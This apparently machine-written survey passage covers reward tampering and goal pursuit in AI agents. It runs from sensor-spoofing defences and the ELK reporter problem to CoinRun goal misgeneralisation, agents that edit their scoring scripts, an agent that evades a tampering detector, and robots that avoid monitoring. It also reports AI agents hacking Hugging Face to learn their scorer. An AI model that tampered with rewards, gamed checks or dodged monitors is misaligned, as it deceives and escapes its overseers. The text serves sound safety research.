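When the system is unsure whether a sensor is compromised, it can run a test. It predicts the next measurements with and without the suspect sensor, then pushes the cart with the force that would make the two predictions differ most, as long as neither prediction includes an unsafe state. The next measurements show which prediction was better. Once the system decides that a sensor is compromised, it switches the sensor off and recalculates its estimate of the recent past without that sensor's data.

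Andersson and Dán compared this with five baselines: a controller with no defence, three filters that give less weight to suspicious readings, and one that ignores every sensor after an alert and relies on prediction. The last even received a signal when the attack ended. Some baselines survived a half-second attack on the encoder. In the three scenarios with longer attacks, every baseline let the pole fall in all 50 runs, because predictions drift when nothing corrects them. The new method failed much less often, since it could keep using the sensors that weren't under attack.

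The system's tests of its own sensors helped most when attacks on two sensors overlapped. After the attack on the encoder ended, the version that never pushed the cart to test a sensor continued to treat the encoder as possibly under attack, while the version that ran these tests stopped doing so sooner. Andersson and Dán had tuned the two versions differently. With simulated attacks, the best setting was to test a sensor when the probability of an attack was between 0.50 and 0.59. Without attacks, that range shrank almost to nothing, so the system never tested a sensor. This matches the example of the covered lens, where a robot that rarely encountered spoofing did better by not checking.

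Apart from such settings, the designers supplied nearly everything the system knew about attacks. They specified which sensors affected which estimates, how false data spread and how often the detector gave false alarms. They also assumed that the attacker could alter readings but not the controls or the software. The system learned none of this from outcome reward, so its success shows that an observation model that includes interference can be useful, but not that training would produce one. The attacks were fixed errors added to the readings. An illusory attack, which keeps false readings consistent with what the victim expects, might raise no alerts.

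### From the simulator to the hardware

A policy trained in simulation can fail on a real robot even when its sensors work correctly. Pinto and colleagues varied the textures, lighting, camera position and depth readings during training, and the resulting policies succeeded in all 15 attempts on the real arm. Policies trained without this variation worked perfectly in the simulator but failed all 15 attempts on the arm. Policies trained with varied textures and lighting but a fixed camera position succeeded in 4 of 15. Five attempts per task is a small sample, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to luck.

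Miki and colleagues partly avoided the problem by giving the policy an elevation map instead of images. The same policy then worked with laser scanners or stereo cameras without retraining, because both produced the same kind of map. But the map leaves out colour and texture, which might have helped to distinguish snow from rock.

In an early version of their simulator, the vertical faces of the stairs sloped slightly, and the policy learned to exploit the slope. The reward correctly recorded that the simulated robot had climbed the stairs, but the technique transferred poorly to real ones, so the researchers rebuilt the simulated stairs out of boxes. Even when the reward is computed from the simulator's true state, a policy can exploit errors in the simulated physics, just as it can exploit a camera.

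So far, the robustness that has carried over to hardware is mostly to natural faults and rough handling. Wang and colleagues covered their robot's camera, shone a flashlight into it and waved a mirror in front of it, and the robot kept walking. Unlike Gleave and colleagues, whose adversary searched for the most damaging pose, nobody in these walking studies searched for the sensor reading most likely to make the robot fall. The two defences against deliberate attacks, the moving camera and the cart-pole, have been tried only in simulation. Even for ordinary walking, *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), which took a simulation-trained humanoid outdoors, calls for continuous human supervision and an emergency stop within reach during hardware tests.

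## Does the agent come to pursue the outcome or the signal that reports it?

Studies show that robots and game-playing agents can learn to recognise misleading observations well enough to be useful. But the agents in those studies could almost never gain from a faked observation, so their behaviour doesn't show whether they were pursuing the outcome or the signal that reported it. To test this, researchers need an environment in which the outcome and the signal always agree at first and later differ.

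### A toy world that widens

Yudkowsky describes such a world on Arbital. At each moment it has these parts:

- E₁, …, Eₙ, hidden variables that describe the environment. E₁ is 1 if there is an apricot on the plate and 0 if there is not.
- S, the agent's main input, which depends on the hidden variables in a complicated way and stands for a video camera.
- R, the reward channel, a simple signal that depends on the hidden variables and the agent's action.
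- A, the agent's action, which helps determine the next state of the environment.

During the first phase of training, the designers limit the agent's actions. If an action is a list of numbers, they might clip each number to the range from 0 to 0.5. Only the variables E₁ to Eₘ change during this phase. The rest stay at zero, which makes R equal to E₁. When the designers lift the limit, the agent can change the other variables too. Setting some of them to certain values produces reward without an apricot, and is easier than getting one.

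The simplest version has two hidden variables. Let E₁ be 1 if the agent serves apricots, and let E₂ be 1 if a crossed wire holds the reward channel on. Let R be 1 if either E₁ or E₂ is 1. Nobody can cross the wire in the first phase, so R = E₁ in every record, and an agent that pursues apricots takes the same actions and earns the same reward as an agent that pursues R. Once crossing the wire is possible and easier than fetching apricots, the agent that pursues R crosses the wire and stops serving apricots.

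Yudkowsky expects current training methods to produce the agent that crosses the wire. An agent still learning from R would do so because crossing the wire now earns a higher reward. Freezing the agent at the end of the first phase might prevent this, but he rules out freezing by requiring the agent to get better at serving apricots as its range of action grows.

He also rules out a sensor that the agent can never corrupt. Suppose one pixel of S always showed whether E₁ was 1, whatever the agent did. An agent that had learned to light up the pixel would always serve apricots and seem to have solved the problem, but it would be pursuing a sensor reading. The reading would match the apricot only because the designers had built that link into the toy world. In a real room, a capable agent could put a television screen in front of any camera.

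### Avoiding tampering or identifying causes

One approach is to train the agent not to tamper with R. The designers widen its range of action in several steps, each of which opens a new and easier way to get R without an apricot. During the early steps, they use an extra signal, Q, to tell the agent when it has gotten R this way. They then switch Q off and keep widening the range. They hope that the agent has learned to leave R alone in general, or to pursue the apricots that R was meant to report.

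In the two-variable world, Q would be 1 whenever the agent crossed the wire. This rules out "get R" as the agent's goal, but "get R without setting off Q" fits the training record just as well as "serve apricots". An agent with that goal would cross the wire as soon as it could disable Q. Yudkowsky therefore insists that the agent must at some point become able to interfere with Q too.

The other way is to identify the cause while the agent is passive and can't disturb any signal. The training method would single out E₁ as the hidden variable that matters, and the agent would keep pursuing E₁ however much its powers grew. Yudkowsky thinks the first way is easier to try with existing tools, but he considers it an ad hoc answer to a deep problem, since it may teach the agent only to refrain from one sort of interference. In the best case, the agent would learn to avoid tampering by identifying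 causes.

It isn't obvious how to single out E₁. An informal forum proposal, *Half-baked idea*, imagines a camera in a room full of animals. A system that looks for things that move and behave like animals might settle on patterns of pixels. But the world contains many more such things than the camera shows, so a model that includes real animals would account for more of them. A commenter replied that the same search might settle on atoms or individual cells.

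In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, Yudkowsky (2016) lists what a convincing demonstration would need. The system must have a causal model of its environment and be able to learn concepts at any level of that model, including raw sense data. It must learn and pursue a goal. It must also be able to spoof its own senses or make fake objects, but still pursue only the real version of the goal.

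Arbital describes the toy world as untested, though related work covers parts of it. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes a gridworld with a tile that lets the agent replace every reward with a number of about 10¹⁶. But its designers built the agent to maximise reward, so they had already decided what it would pursue. Everitt and colleagues describe a world of rocks and diamonds in which the agent can alter its view, but they ran no experiments there. Later benchmarks on measurement tampering test whether a detector can spot fakes, not what an agent pursues.

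### The label comes from the button

In the toy world, the training record fits both goals equally well. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* gives a reason to expect that real training labels will favour the signal, which would be worse.

In its example, the designers want a strawberry on a pedestal. One person puts objects in front of the system's camera, and a second person presses a button when she sees a strawberry there. The label is the last link in a chain:

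strawberry on pedestal → she sees it → she decides it is a strawberry → she presses the button

Suppose the training set has 1,000 scenes. In two of them, a plastic strawberry fools her. In another, she slips on a banana peel and hits the button by accident while a scarf is on the pedestal. The hypothesis that the label means "strawberry on the pedestal" is right about 997 scenes. "Whatever she takes for a strawberry" is right about 999, and "whatever presses the button" is right about all 1,000, provided that the system can see the banana peel. A later link in the causal chain reflects the effects of every earlier link, so a hypothesis about it never has to predict the label worse than a hypothesis about an earlier one.

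A preference for simple explanations could still favour the strawberry. Recording which 3 of the 1,000 labels are exceptions takes about 27 bits. If the system would need more than that to describe the woman and her button, "strawberry, with three exceptions" is the shorter explanation. But with a million scenes and the same error rate, recording the exceptions takes about 29,000 bits. A system that already models people for other reasons could also need few extra bits to describe the woman. The problem may therefore appear late, when a system that once understood only strawberries also understands the people who label them.

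Arbital discusses several remedies. The system could stay close to the training examples, even buying the same brand from the same supermarket. It could describe the competing interpretations and ask people which one they meant. Or its designers could forbid the learned concept from depending on the woman or the button. Even with that ban, the system might describe the object on the pedestal in so much detail that the description in effect predicted her reaction, and a good plastic strawberry would count again.

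Outcome reward removes part of this problem. If a simulator computes the label from the true contents of the pedestal, there are no fooled observers and no banana peels, so all 1,000 labels are right. The signal and the outcome then predict the labels equally well.

### A goal that refers to the world

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski compares three ways to teach a system a goal, using the example of building bridges.

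The simplest approach is to train a classifier on observations of bridges and other things, and have the system seek observations that are classified as bridges. The system could then play a video of a bridge in front of its camera. The designers could add an example in which someone puts a television in front of the camera, and label it as a failure. But they can't think of every trick in advance, and the rest of the system may keep learning while the classifier stays the same.

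In Demski's next approach, the system learns a model of the world purely by predicting what will happen, and the designers then train a classifier on the model's states. This should handle tricks that nobody anticipated, because a plan to show a video of a bridge doesn't involve building one. If the system later revises its model, the designers can retrain the classifier on the original examples. Hibbard's proposal to reward an agent for its beliefs uses a similar idea.

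Demski objects that people still have to label the examples. A positive label could mean "there is a bridge", or it could mean "people labelled this situation as a bridge when they trained this system". The second reading always predicts the labels at least as accurately as the first. If the designers label the television as a failure, for instance, the second reading predicts failure too. No extra example can count against it, because that example would need both a positive and a negative label.

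Demski argues that no number of labels can rule out this reading, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is. It sounds contrived, and a learner biased toward simple concepts might never arrive at it.

His third approach is to have people evaluate the system's hypotheses. They might classify imaginary cases, including a world that contains a bridge but no people to judge it. In that world, "there is a bridge" is true and "people labelled this as a bridge" is false, so the system could use the designers' answer to distinguish the two hypotheses. For this to work, the system would have to explain its model of the world in terms people can understand, which is itself a hard problem.

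### Translating or simulating

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine a system that has to answer such questions about its own model. In their example, an AI operates the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A network called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible plan, people judge which forecasts look good, and the system carries out the best-looking plan. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

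A predictor that correctly forecasts a tampered video must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that draws on this computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they can be sure of the answer, hoping it will also answer truthfully about scenes they can't follow.

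Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator looks up the diamond's position in the predictor's model and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the forecast video would believe and gives that as its answer. If a plan lets a robber take the diamond and leave a photograph of it over the lens, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is there.

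If people judge every training scene correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers. If people sometimes make mistakes, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces those mistakes. If the SmartVault then uses the human simulator's answers to choose its plans, it again has an incentive to fool the camera.

Adding a preference for honest-looking reporters is harder than it seems. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the direct translator knows facts that a person watching the video would not. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* replies that a human simulator could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. It would pick one of the worlds that a viewer would consider possible and answer as if that world were real, so its answers would vary without being true.

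These counterexamples show only what could happen, because Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for any plausible case in which a training method fails. They say it isn't obvious which reporter the training would find.

### An agent that runs the experiment

An agent that acts can test what its labels mean as well as interpret them. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. Its designers send a large reward when something in the world satisfies them, and the agent has to find out what that was. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward was what satisfied them, and Cohen and colleagues argue that "no observation can refute that".

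*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) explains why such an agent would experiment. The agent gives some probability to two models of the world, one in which its reward is whatever number someone enters at a keyboard and another in which its reward is how satisfied the operators are. It gains by seizing the keyboard to see which model is correct, because it can then choose its strategy accordingly.

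Suppose serving apricots earns 0.8 a day, and seizing the keyboard earns 1 a day under the keyboard model and nothing under the satisfaction model. The agent has 1,000 days left and gives the keyboard model a probability of only 5%. It can try the keyboard for one day and go back to apricots if that fails. The expected gain from trying is

0.05 × (0.2 × 1,000) − 0.95 × 0.8 = 9.24,

so it tries. It would do so at any probability above about 0.4%. A real attempt might be costly or impossible to undo, which would raise this threshold.

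The test also favours the signal. As Arbital points out, if the system presses the button when there is no strawberry, the button still registers a positive label. Pressing it interferes with the channel meant to carry information about strawberries. If a simulator instead computed the reward from the true state, and the agent could not tamper with that computation, seizing the keyboard would earn no reward and the agent would learn that the signal did not determine its reward.

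The 2020 paper's remedy is a pessimistic agent, which values each plan by the worst result that any sufficiently plausible model predicts. Seizing the keyboard is then worth 0 a day, because that is what the satisfaction model predicts, while serving apricots is worth 0.8. The agent therefore never runs the test, as long as it considers the satisfaction model sufficiently plausible.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that treats reward as evidence about what its designers value. A constraint on the agent's actions, defined in terms of its beliefs, removes the incentive to wirehead without a list of forbidden actions. Slides by de Font Reaulx (2026) develop a similar idea, in which reward is an observation about a hidden value rather than the target. Cohen and colleagues discuss five other approaches, including imitation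 learning and risk aversion, and have concerns about all of them. In The Decoder, they conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

### Must an agent want its reward?

Some alignment researchers see reward as a quantity that the training algorithm uses to change the network, not as a message about the goal. They reject the idea that a trained agent works out what its reward refers to and then pursues it.

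Policy-gradient training, a common family of methods, makes the actions that led to reward more likely. When an agent fetches an apricot, its network is presumably processing fruit, plates and distances, so the update strengthens those computations. Nothing in the update adds a desire for reward. Training does select for agents that get reward, but it selects just as strongly for agents that get whatever always accompanies reward, such as apricots on plates.

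If this agent later becomes clever enough to realise that a button produces its reward, it will already be pursuing apricots. It can foresee that pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing and leave it fetching fewer apricots, so it has a reason not to press it. A person may refuse an addictive drug for the same reason, even if she expects to enjoy it.

This reply depends on the agent not finding the button too early. An agent that presses it by chance gets the reward, and the update makes pressing more likely. Proponents suggest keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand the consequences. That can be difficult, because an agent that tries the crossed wire in one episode in 1,000 will have tried it about 1,000 times after a million episodes. Leike and colleagues' gridworld agents, which explored freely, learned to stand under the bucket.

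The reply also doesn't apply to every kind of agent. AIXI maximises reward by definition, and an agent that plans by predicting its future reward comes close to doing so. Some critics expect capable agents to be like this. Language models have also read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already be inclined to reason about how to satisfy a grader, and training can strengthen that inclination. In July 2026, AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that the agents' most common reason for joining in was to learn how their scorer worked (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

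Both sides can accept that a perfect training record is compatible with either goal, but they disagree about how training determines which one the agent learns. The arguments about strawberries, bridges and the SmartVault depend on the assumption that a learner finds whatever best predicts its labels. This fairly describes a reporter or a learned reward function, since training adjusts those networks to predict labels. It fits a policy less well, because training adjusts a policy to act without requiring it to work out what the reward means.

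Cohen and colleagues' argument depends on the agent weighing hypotheses about its reward and planning accordingly. Their opponents can accept that such an agent would tamper but deny that ordinary training produces one. But they must also assume that an agent trained this way won't stumble on tampering while reward can still reinforce it. These premises may hold for some training methods and not others.

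### Running past the coin

Experiments can at least show, in simple cases, which of two goals an agent learns when both fit its training equally well. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past monsters and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10, for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

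The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes two other failures by their remedies. The remedy for a badly specified reward is to specify it better, and the remedy for wireheading is to design the system so that the agent can't control the reward signal. Neither would have helped here, because the reward for the coin was correct and the agents had no way to alter it.

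An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so its success rate has to be compared with a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 *CoinRun* levels with the coin at the end and tested it on 50,000 with the coin placed at random. They compared it with a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right, and with two versions of their own method, ACE.

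| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Levels in which it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Program that always goes right | 55.50% | 44.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 40.87% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidate goals | 65.42% | 34.58% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.70% | 28.30% |

Armstrong and colleagues think the standard agent's small lead over the program comes from its skill at avoiding monsters and holes. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view behind it.

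ACE produced two candidate goals from 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward. One matched getting the coin and the other matched reaching the end. In one version, the agent pursued the average of the two. In the other, a person chose the right goal from pictures illustrating each candidate, and the agent trained further on it. This second version is a small working example of asking people what they meant. The method is proprietary, and its developers ran the test themselves. Even their best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels.

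Moving the coin during training also helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in 2% of the training levels, agents became much less likely to run past it, by about a factor of three in an early version of the results. Placing it at random in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the last 20% of a training level, and agents learned to get coins anywhere in the level.

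Sometimes more variation than this is needed. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is always in the top right corner during training. When they moved the cheese within a region near the corner, agents kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large. They also trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The training reward didn't distinguish colour from shape, so the preference came from the network and the training method.

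Langosco and colleagues also found that the CoinRun agent's critic estimated much higher future reward near the end wall, and that the coin made no clear difference to its estimates. They then let the agent pass through the wall. An agent pursuing what its critic valued would have stayed there, but this one kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, so neither had learned to value the coin.

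The CoinRun result supports the claim that agents need not pursue their reward, since the actor did not follow even its own critic's prediction of it. But the result weakens the hope that agents will pursue the outcome instead. CoinRun is also a much easier test than Yudkowsky's toy world, because the agent has no way to fake a coin.

Moving the coin works because designers can put the coin and the wall in different places. They can also separate apricots from pictures of apricots by showing the agent pictures and giving no reward for them. They can't separate apricots from the training reward this way, because every training example that rewards the agent for an apricot also gives it the reward.

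## Where can a training signal about real outcomes come from?

An agent can earn reward for real apricots only if a person or a program finds out whether the apricots are real. This was easy in CoinRun, because the game's code records when the agent reaches the coin. For most tasks, someone has to measure the outcome in a way the agent can't corrupt. There are several ways to do this, but all take work and none suits every task.

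### Reading the answer from a simulator

The designers of the SmartVault want the diamond to stay in the vault. They could ignore the cameras during training and reward the AI according to whether the diamond is there. In a real vault, they would need another sensor to check this. In a simulated vault, the program stores the diamond's position, so the training code can read it. The designers would train the AI in the simulation, deploy it in the real vault, and try to keep it from working out which one it was in.

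It is very hard to build a simulation so good that the AI behaves the same way in the real vault. Engineers struggle with this even for simple robots. For example, one four-legged robot learned to exploit the sloping faces of its simulated stairs. A more capable AI makes the problem harder because it can notice more differences between the simulation and the world. A policy that guarded the diamond only in simulation would earn the same full reward in training as one that always guarded it.

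The simulation also has to include spoofs, such as the covered lens, and represent the outcome the designers care about. A simulator can easily store a diamond's position, but not whether a patient would have been glad of a treatment.

### Checking the machine instead of the screen

An agent that uses a computer can train on a real one, which leaves a smaller gap between training and deployment. Suppose its task is to save a report in a shared folder. The designers could show the final screenshot to another model and ask whether the agent succeeded. That check gives an appearance reward, because the screen might read "Saved" when the file went to the wrong folder. Or they could run a script that opens the folder and reads the file, which is much closer to an outcome reward.

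If the agent completes 60 tasks out of 100 and the judge approves those and 5 of the failures, the judge is wrong only 5% of the time. But training strengthens whatever produced those 5 screenshots as much as it strengthens real success. If false successes are easier to produce than real ones, they will become more common. A script that checks the machine's state avoids this, but somebody has to write one for each task. A script also tests only what its author thought of, so one that looks for a file with the right name would accept an empty file.

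The script is software, so an agent that can edit files may be able to edit it. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how often language-model agents do this in machine-learning work. Each agent tried to improve a model that assessed credit risk, recognised images or classified the sentiment of a text. The agent's folder held the training code, the data and the script that computed the model's score.

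The researchers tested two protections. One computed the score with a clean copy of the scoring code kept outside the folder, and the other blocked access to the test data during training. They tried both against a scripted attack that altered the scoring code and read the test data, and then against ordinary agents told only to improve the score.

| Protection | Scripted attack corrupted the score | Scripted attack used test data | Ordinary agents compromised the evaluation |
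|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Clean scoring code | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Blocked test data | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Scoring from the clean copy increased the median running time by about 25–31% with the ordinary agents. Using both protections added only about 2% for a control agent that changed nothing. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra evaluation runs and checks that active agents trigger. The added time seems modest for a score the agent can't rewrite.

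The 50% figure is harder to interpret. It was the same for both language models, and two agent designs each ran half of the episodes, so one design may have edited the scoring code every time and the other never. The models were also small and from 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a current agent would tamper.

The scripted attack shows why clean scoring code isn't always enough. If a model trains on the test answers, the scoring code can correctly report that the model got them right even though it has learned nothing useful. Designers have to protect the test data as well as the scoring code.

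Atinafu and Cohen used the protected score only to evaluate agents, though they suggest using it for training in future work. They also did not study escapes from the operating system. An agent that can break out of its workspace might reach the clean copy too.

### What one reward signal can't reveal

A clean copy of the scoring code helps because the designers know which copy to trust. An agent that has only a possibly corrupt reward signal, and no information about how the corruption works, is much worse off, as Everitt and colleagues prove in the 2017 paper that introduced the robot in the shower.

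In the earlier example, the robot's sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0.6 while it cleans. The shower may be short-circuiting the sensor, in which case the true rewards are 0 and 0.6. But the shower reading could also be right and the cleaning reading too high, with true rewards of 1 and 0.4. The robot gets the same readings in both cases, so it has to act the same way.

| Policy | Loss per step if the shower reading is false | Loss per step if the cleaning reading is false |
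|---|---|---|
| Always clean | 0 | 0.6 |
| Always shower | 0.6 | 0 |
| Divide time equally | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The loss is how much less true reward the robot gets than a robot that knows which world it is in. The lowest loss the robot can guarantee is 0.3, half of the worst possible loss.

The paper's no-free-lunch theorem generalises this example. For any world, there is a mirror world in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and a different corruption produces the same readings. Over t steps, a policy's true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so any policy that gains reward in one world loses the same amount in the other. If the designers can't rule out any kind of corruption, every policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst policy.

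Everitt and colleagues also show that their agent that maximises expected true reward can fail for lack of evidence, even in an easy environment where it can go anywhere and most states are good. They construct cases with 100 suspect states, at most two of them corrupt, in which the agent can lose 0.99 per step out of a possible 1 because it settles on the state that looks best, which is corrupt.

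The robot can't learn the truth about the shower because it gets information about the shower only while standing in it. Richer feedback would let it learn about the shower from somewhere else, for example by asking a person in the kitchen. Suppose at most q locations corrupt what the robot observes. Everitt and colleagues prove that the robot can learn the shower's true reward if it gets reports on the shower from a location that the designers have made safe, or from more than 2q locations. With q = 1, three locations are enough, because at most one report is false and the majority is therefore correct.

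Different kinds of feedback meet these conditions to different degrees:

- **Ordinary reward** comes only from the current state, so it meets them only if nothing is corrupt.
- **Watching a person act** mostly reveals which nearby states she prefers. It can mislead an agent that misperceives her actions in a corrupt state.
- **Stories** about what people value can describe any state, and the agent can hear them in many places.
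- **Careful evaluations** by a supervisor can take place in a laboratory that the designers have secured.

The theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the robot is and not on what it asks about. A majority vote doesn't help if everyone reporting saw the same fake.

If richer feedback isn't available, designers can make the agent choose at random among many states with high readings instead of going to the state with the highest reading. When at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and good states are plentiful, this limits the average loss to about 0.06 per step. The agent gives up some true reward to reduce its chance of settling on a corrupt state.

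### A reward that the agent can pick up

In most simulators, nothing in the simulated world can alter the reward signal the agent receives. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform where the agent can alter it. The platform stores the reward as the distance between two blocks in a 3D world, and the agent can push or carry the blocks like any other object. Moving one block changes only the next reading, while moving the other changes all later readings. The researchers can still get the true reward from the simulator, but they use it to evaluate the agent rather than train it.

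*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) used this platform to test a way of learning from feedback that the agent can corrupt. A supervisor scores possible actions, taking their long-term consequences into account. The agent tries to choose the highest-scoring action at each step, without planning ahead.

Normally, the agent would get a score for the action it had just taken, so a tampering action could raise its own score. With decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. Training then uses the score to adjust only the probability of the action the agent asked about.

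Suppose the supervisor gives 1 for serving an apricot and 0 for pressing a button that adds 10 to the next score. If the agent is scored on the action it takes, serving gets 1 and pressing the button gets 10, so training favours the button. Now suppose the agent uses decoupled approval, which means it asks for a score on an action chosen independently of the one it takes. If it presses the button 10% of the time, the button adds 10 × 0.1 = 1 to the average score, whichever action the agent asks about. Serving then gets 2 on average and pressing the button gets 1, the same difference as without tampering.

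Uesato and colleagues prove that, on average, training makes the same updates as it would with uncorrupted scores. Their proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score for every question. This would not hold if the agent could raise the score only for questions about the button. For example, pressing the button might add 20 to those scores and nothing to the others. If the agent presses it 10% of the time, the button scores 2 on average and serving scores 1, so training favours the button. If the agent presses it only 1% of the time, the button scores 0.2 on average and serving still scores higher. Uesato and colleagues suspect, but don't prove, that the method can tolerate such tampering if it is rare enough.

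In the task used to test the method, small apples are worth 1 point and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. An episode counts as tampering if the observed feedback ever differs from the true feedback by more than 10. The results below are averages over two training runs for most agents.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| True reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |
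| Ordinary reward stored in blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward plus a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |

(Q-learning estimates the value of each action and usually picks the one with the highest estimate.)

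Most of the improvement over ordinary reward came before decoupling was added, because an agent that considers only its next score has no reason to cross the room to reach the blocks. The agents that asked about their own actions gathered apples as intended but tampered when their route took them close to a block. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The best decoupled agent's 6% rate matched that of the agent with a secure channel, which had nothing to gain by moving the blocks and presumably disturbed them by accident.

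The tampering detector was a neural network trained on examples of tampering, and it detected every new case by an ordinary agent. Uesato and colleagues then trained an agent that lost reward when the detector flagged tampering, but the agent eventually learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. It tampered without triggering the detector's cutoff in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval doesn't depend on recognising tampering, so an agent can't evade it this way.

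Uesato and colleagues' experiment shows how decoupled approval can protect good feedback from tampering, but an accurate supervisor still has to provide that feedback. In the experiment, the approval scores came from a network trained on the true reward through a secure channel. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent never took and predict what would have followed. Most agents also trained on about 100 million steps of experience, far more than a person could score.

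### Learning when nobody is watching

Even an accurate supervisor won't always be present. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from home sensors. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it may get no feedback, even though the spill is just as bad.

The model has two connected systems, an environment and a monitor. The environment produces a true reward, rᵉ, for what the robot does. The monitor determines whether the robot observes that reward, receives an imperfect version of it, or gets a symbol, ⊥, meaning that the reward is unobservable. The robot can take actions that affect the monitor, such as asking its owner to watch, and these have their own reward or penalty, rᵐ. The robot's goal is to maximise the discounted sum of rᵉ + rᵐ, including the rewards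 it never observes.

An agent must not treat ⊥, the symbol for missing feedback, as a reward of zero. Suppose a robot breaks half the dishes it washes. Its owner gives it 1 for washing a dish and −3 for breaking one, so it averages −1 when she is watching. If the robot treats missing feedback as zero, it appears to do better when she is out, and it may learn to avoid her or disable the sensors. In a monitored decision process, its true average is −1 whether or not she is there, so avoiding her gains nothing. The designers still need a learning method that distinguishes missing rewards from zero rewards, because the robot can't observe its rewards when she is out.

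Monitoring may be worthwhile even if it greatly reduces the reward from the monitored job. Suppose the robot has 1,000 jobs to do, and its usual cleaning method earns a reward of 0.5 per job. A new method is equally likely to earn 1 or 0 per job, and having someone inspect the result reduces the robot's reward by 0.2. One inspected trial reveals which method is better. The robot can then expect 0.75 per job for the remaining 999 jobs, so the trial raises its expected total by about 250. If there were only one job, the trial would lose 0.2 on average.

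Once the robot knows what to do, it has no reason to keep giving up reward for feedback. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can press a button to turn monitoring on, but it loses reward while monitoring is on. The best policy is to go straight to the goal with monitoring off and collect a reward that the agent never observes. This is efficient if the environment stays the same. But if someone later starts spoofing the robot's camera, the robot won't find out if it has stopped requesting feedback.

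The robot also needs a way to judge work that nobody inspects. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, study agents that generalise from monitored states to unmonitored ones. The robot might learn to predict the owner's feedback from its observations and use those predictions when she is out. The inspected cases would have to include some spoofs, or the robot could learn to predict high reward for any image of a clean floor.

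### Waiting to see what happens

A supervisor can also make better judgements by waiting. A person may approve of a wax apricot when she sees it, but she will change her mind when she bites into it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to chatbots that give advice. People usually rate a conversation as soon as it ends, so their rating depends on what they expect to happen, and a chatbot can raise its rating by making them too optimistic.

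One approach is to let the evaluator learn the outcome of a conversation with a chatbot before rating it. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so the designers simulate them. A language model plays a shopper who talks to the chatbot and chooses a product, and the simulation reveals whether the product meets the shopper's needs. The simulated outcome may be wrong, but the chatbot has no incentive to distort it if the chatbot's words can't influence the prediction. The designers can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the prompt for the model that predicts the outcome.

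Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated shoppers, then tested two of them with 200 people. Each person looked for a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the features only by asking the chatbot. After choosing whether to buy, they rated the chatbot. Those who bought something then learned whether it had the feature, and everyone rated the chatbot again. The true utility was −1 for buying a product without the feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a product with the feature, with a lower score if a cheaper product also had it.

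| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
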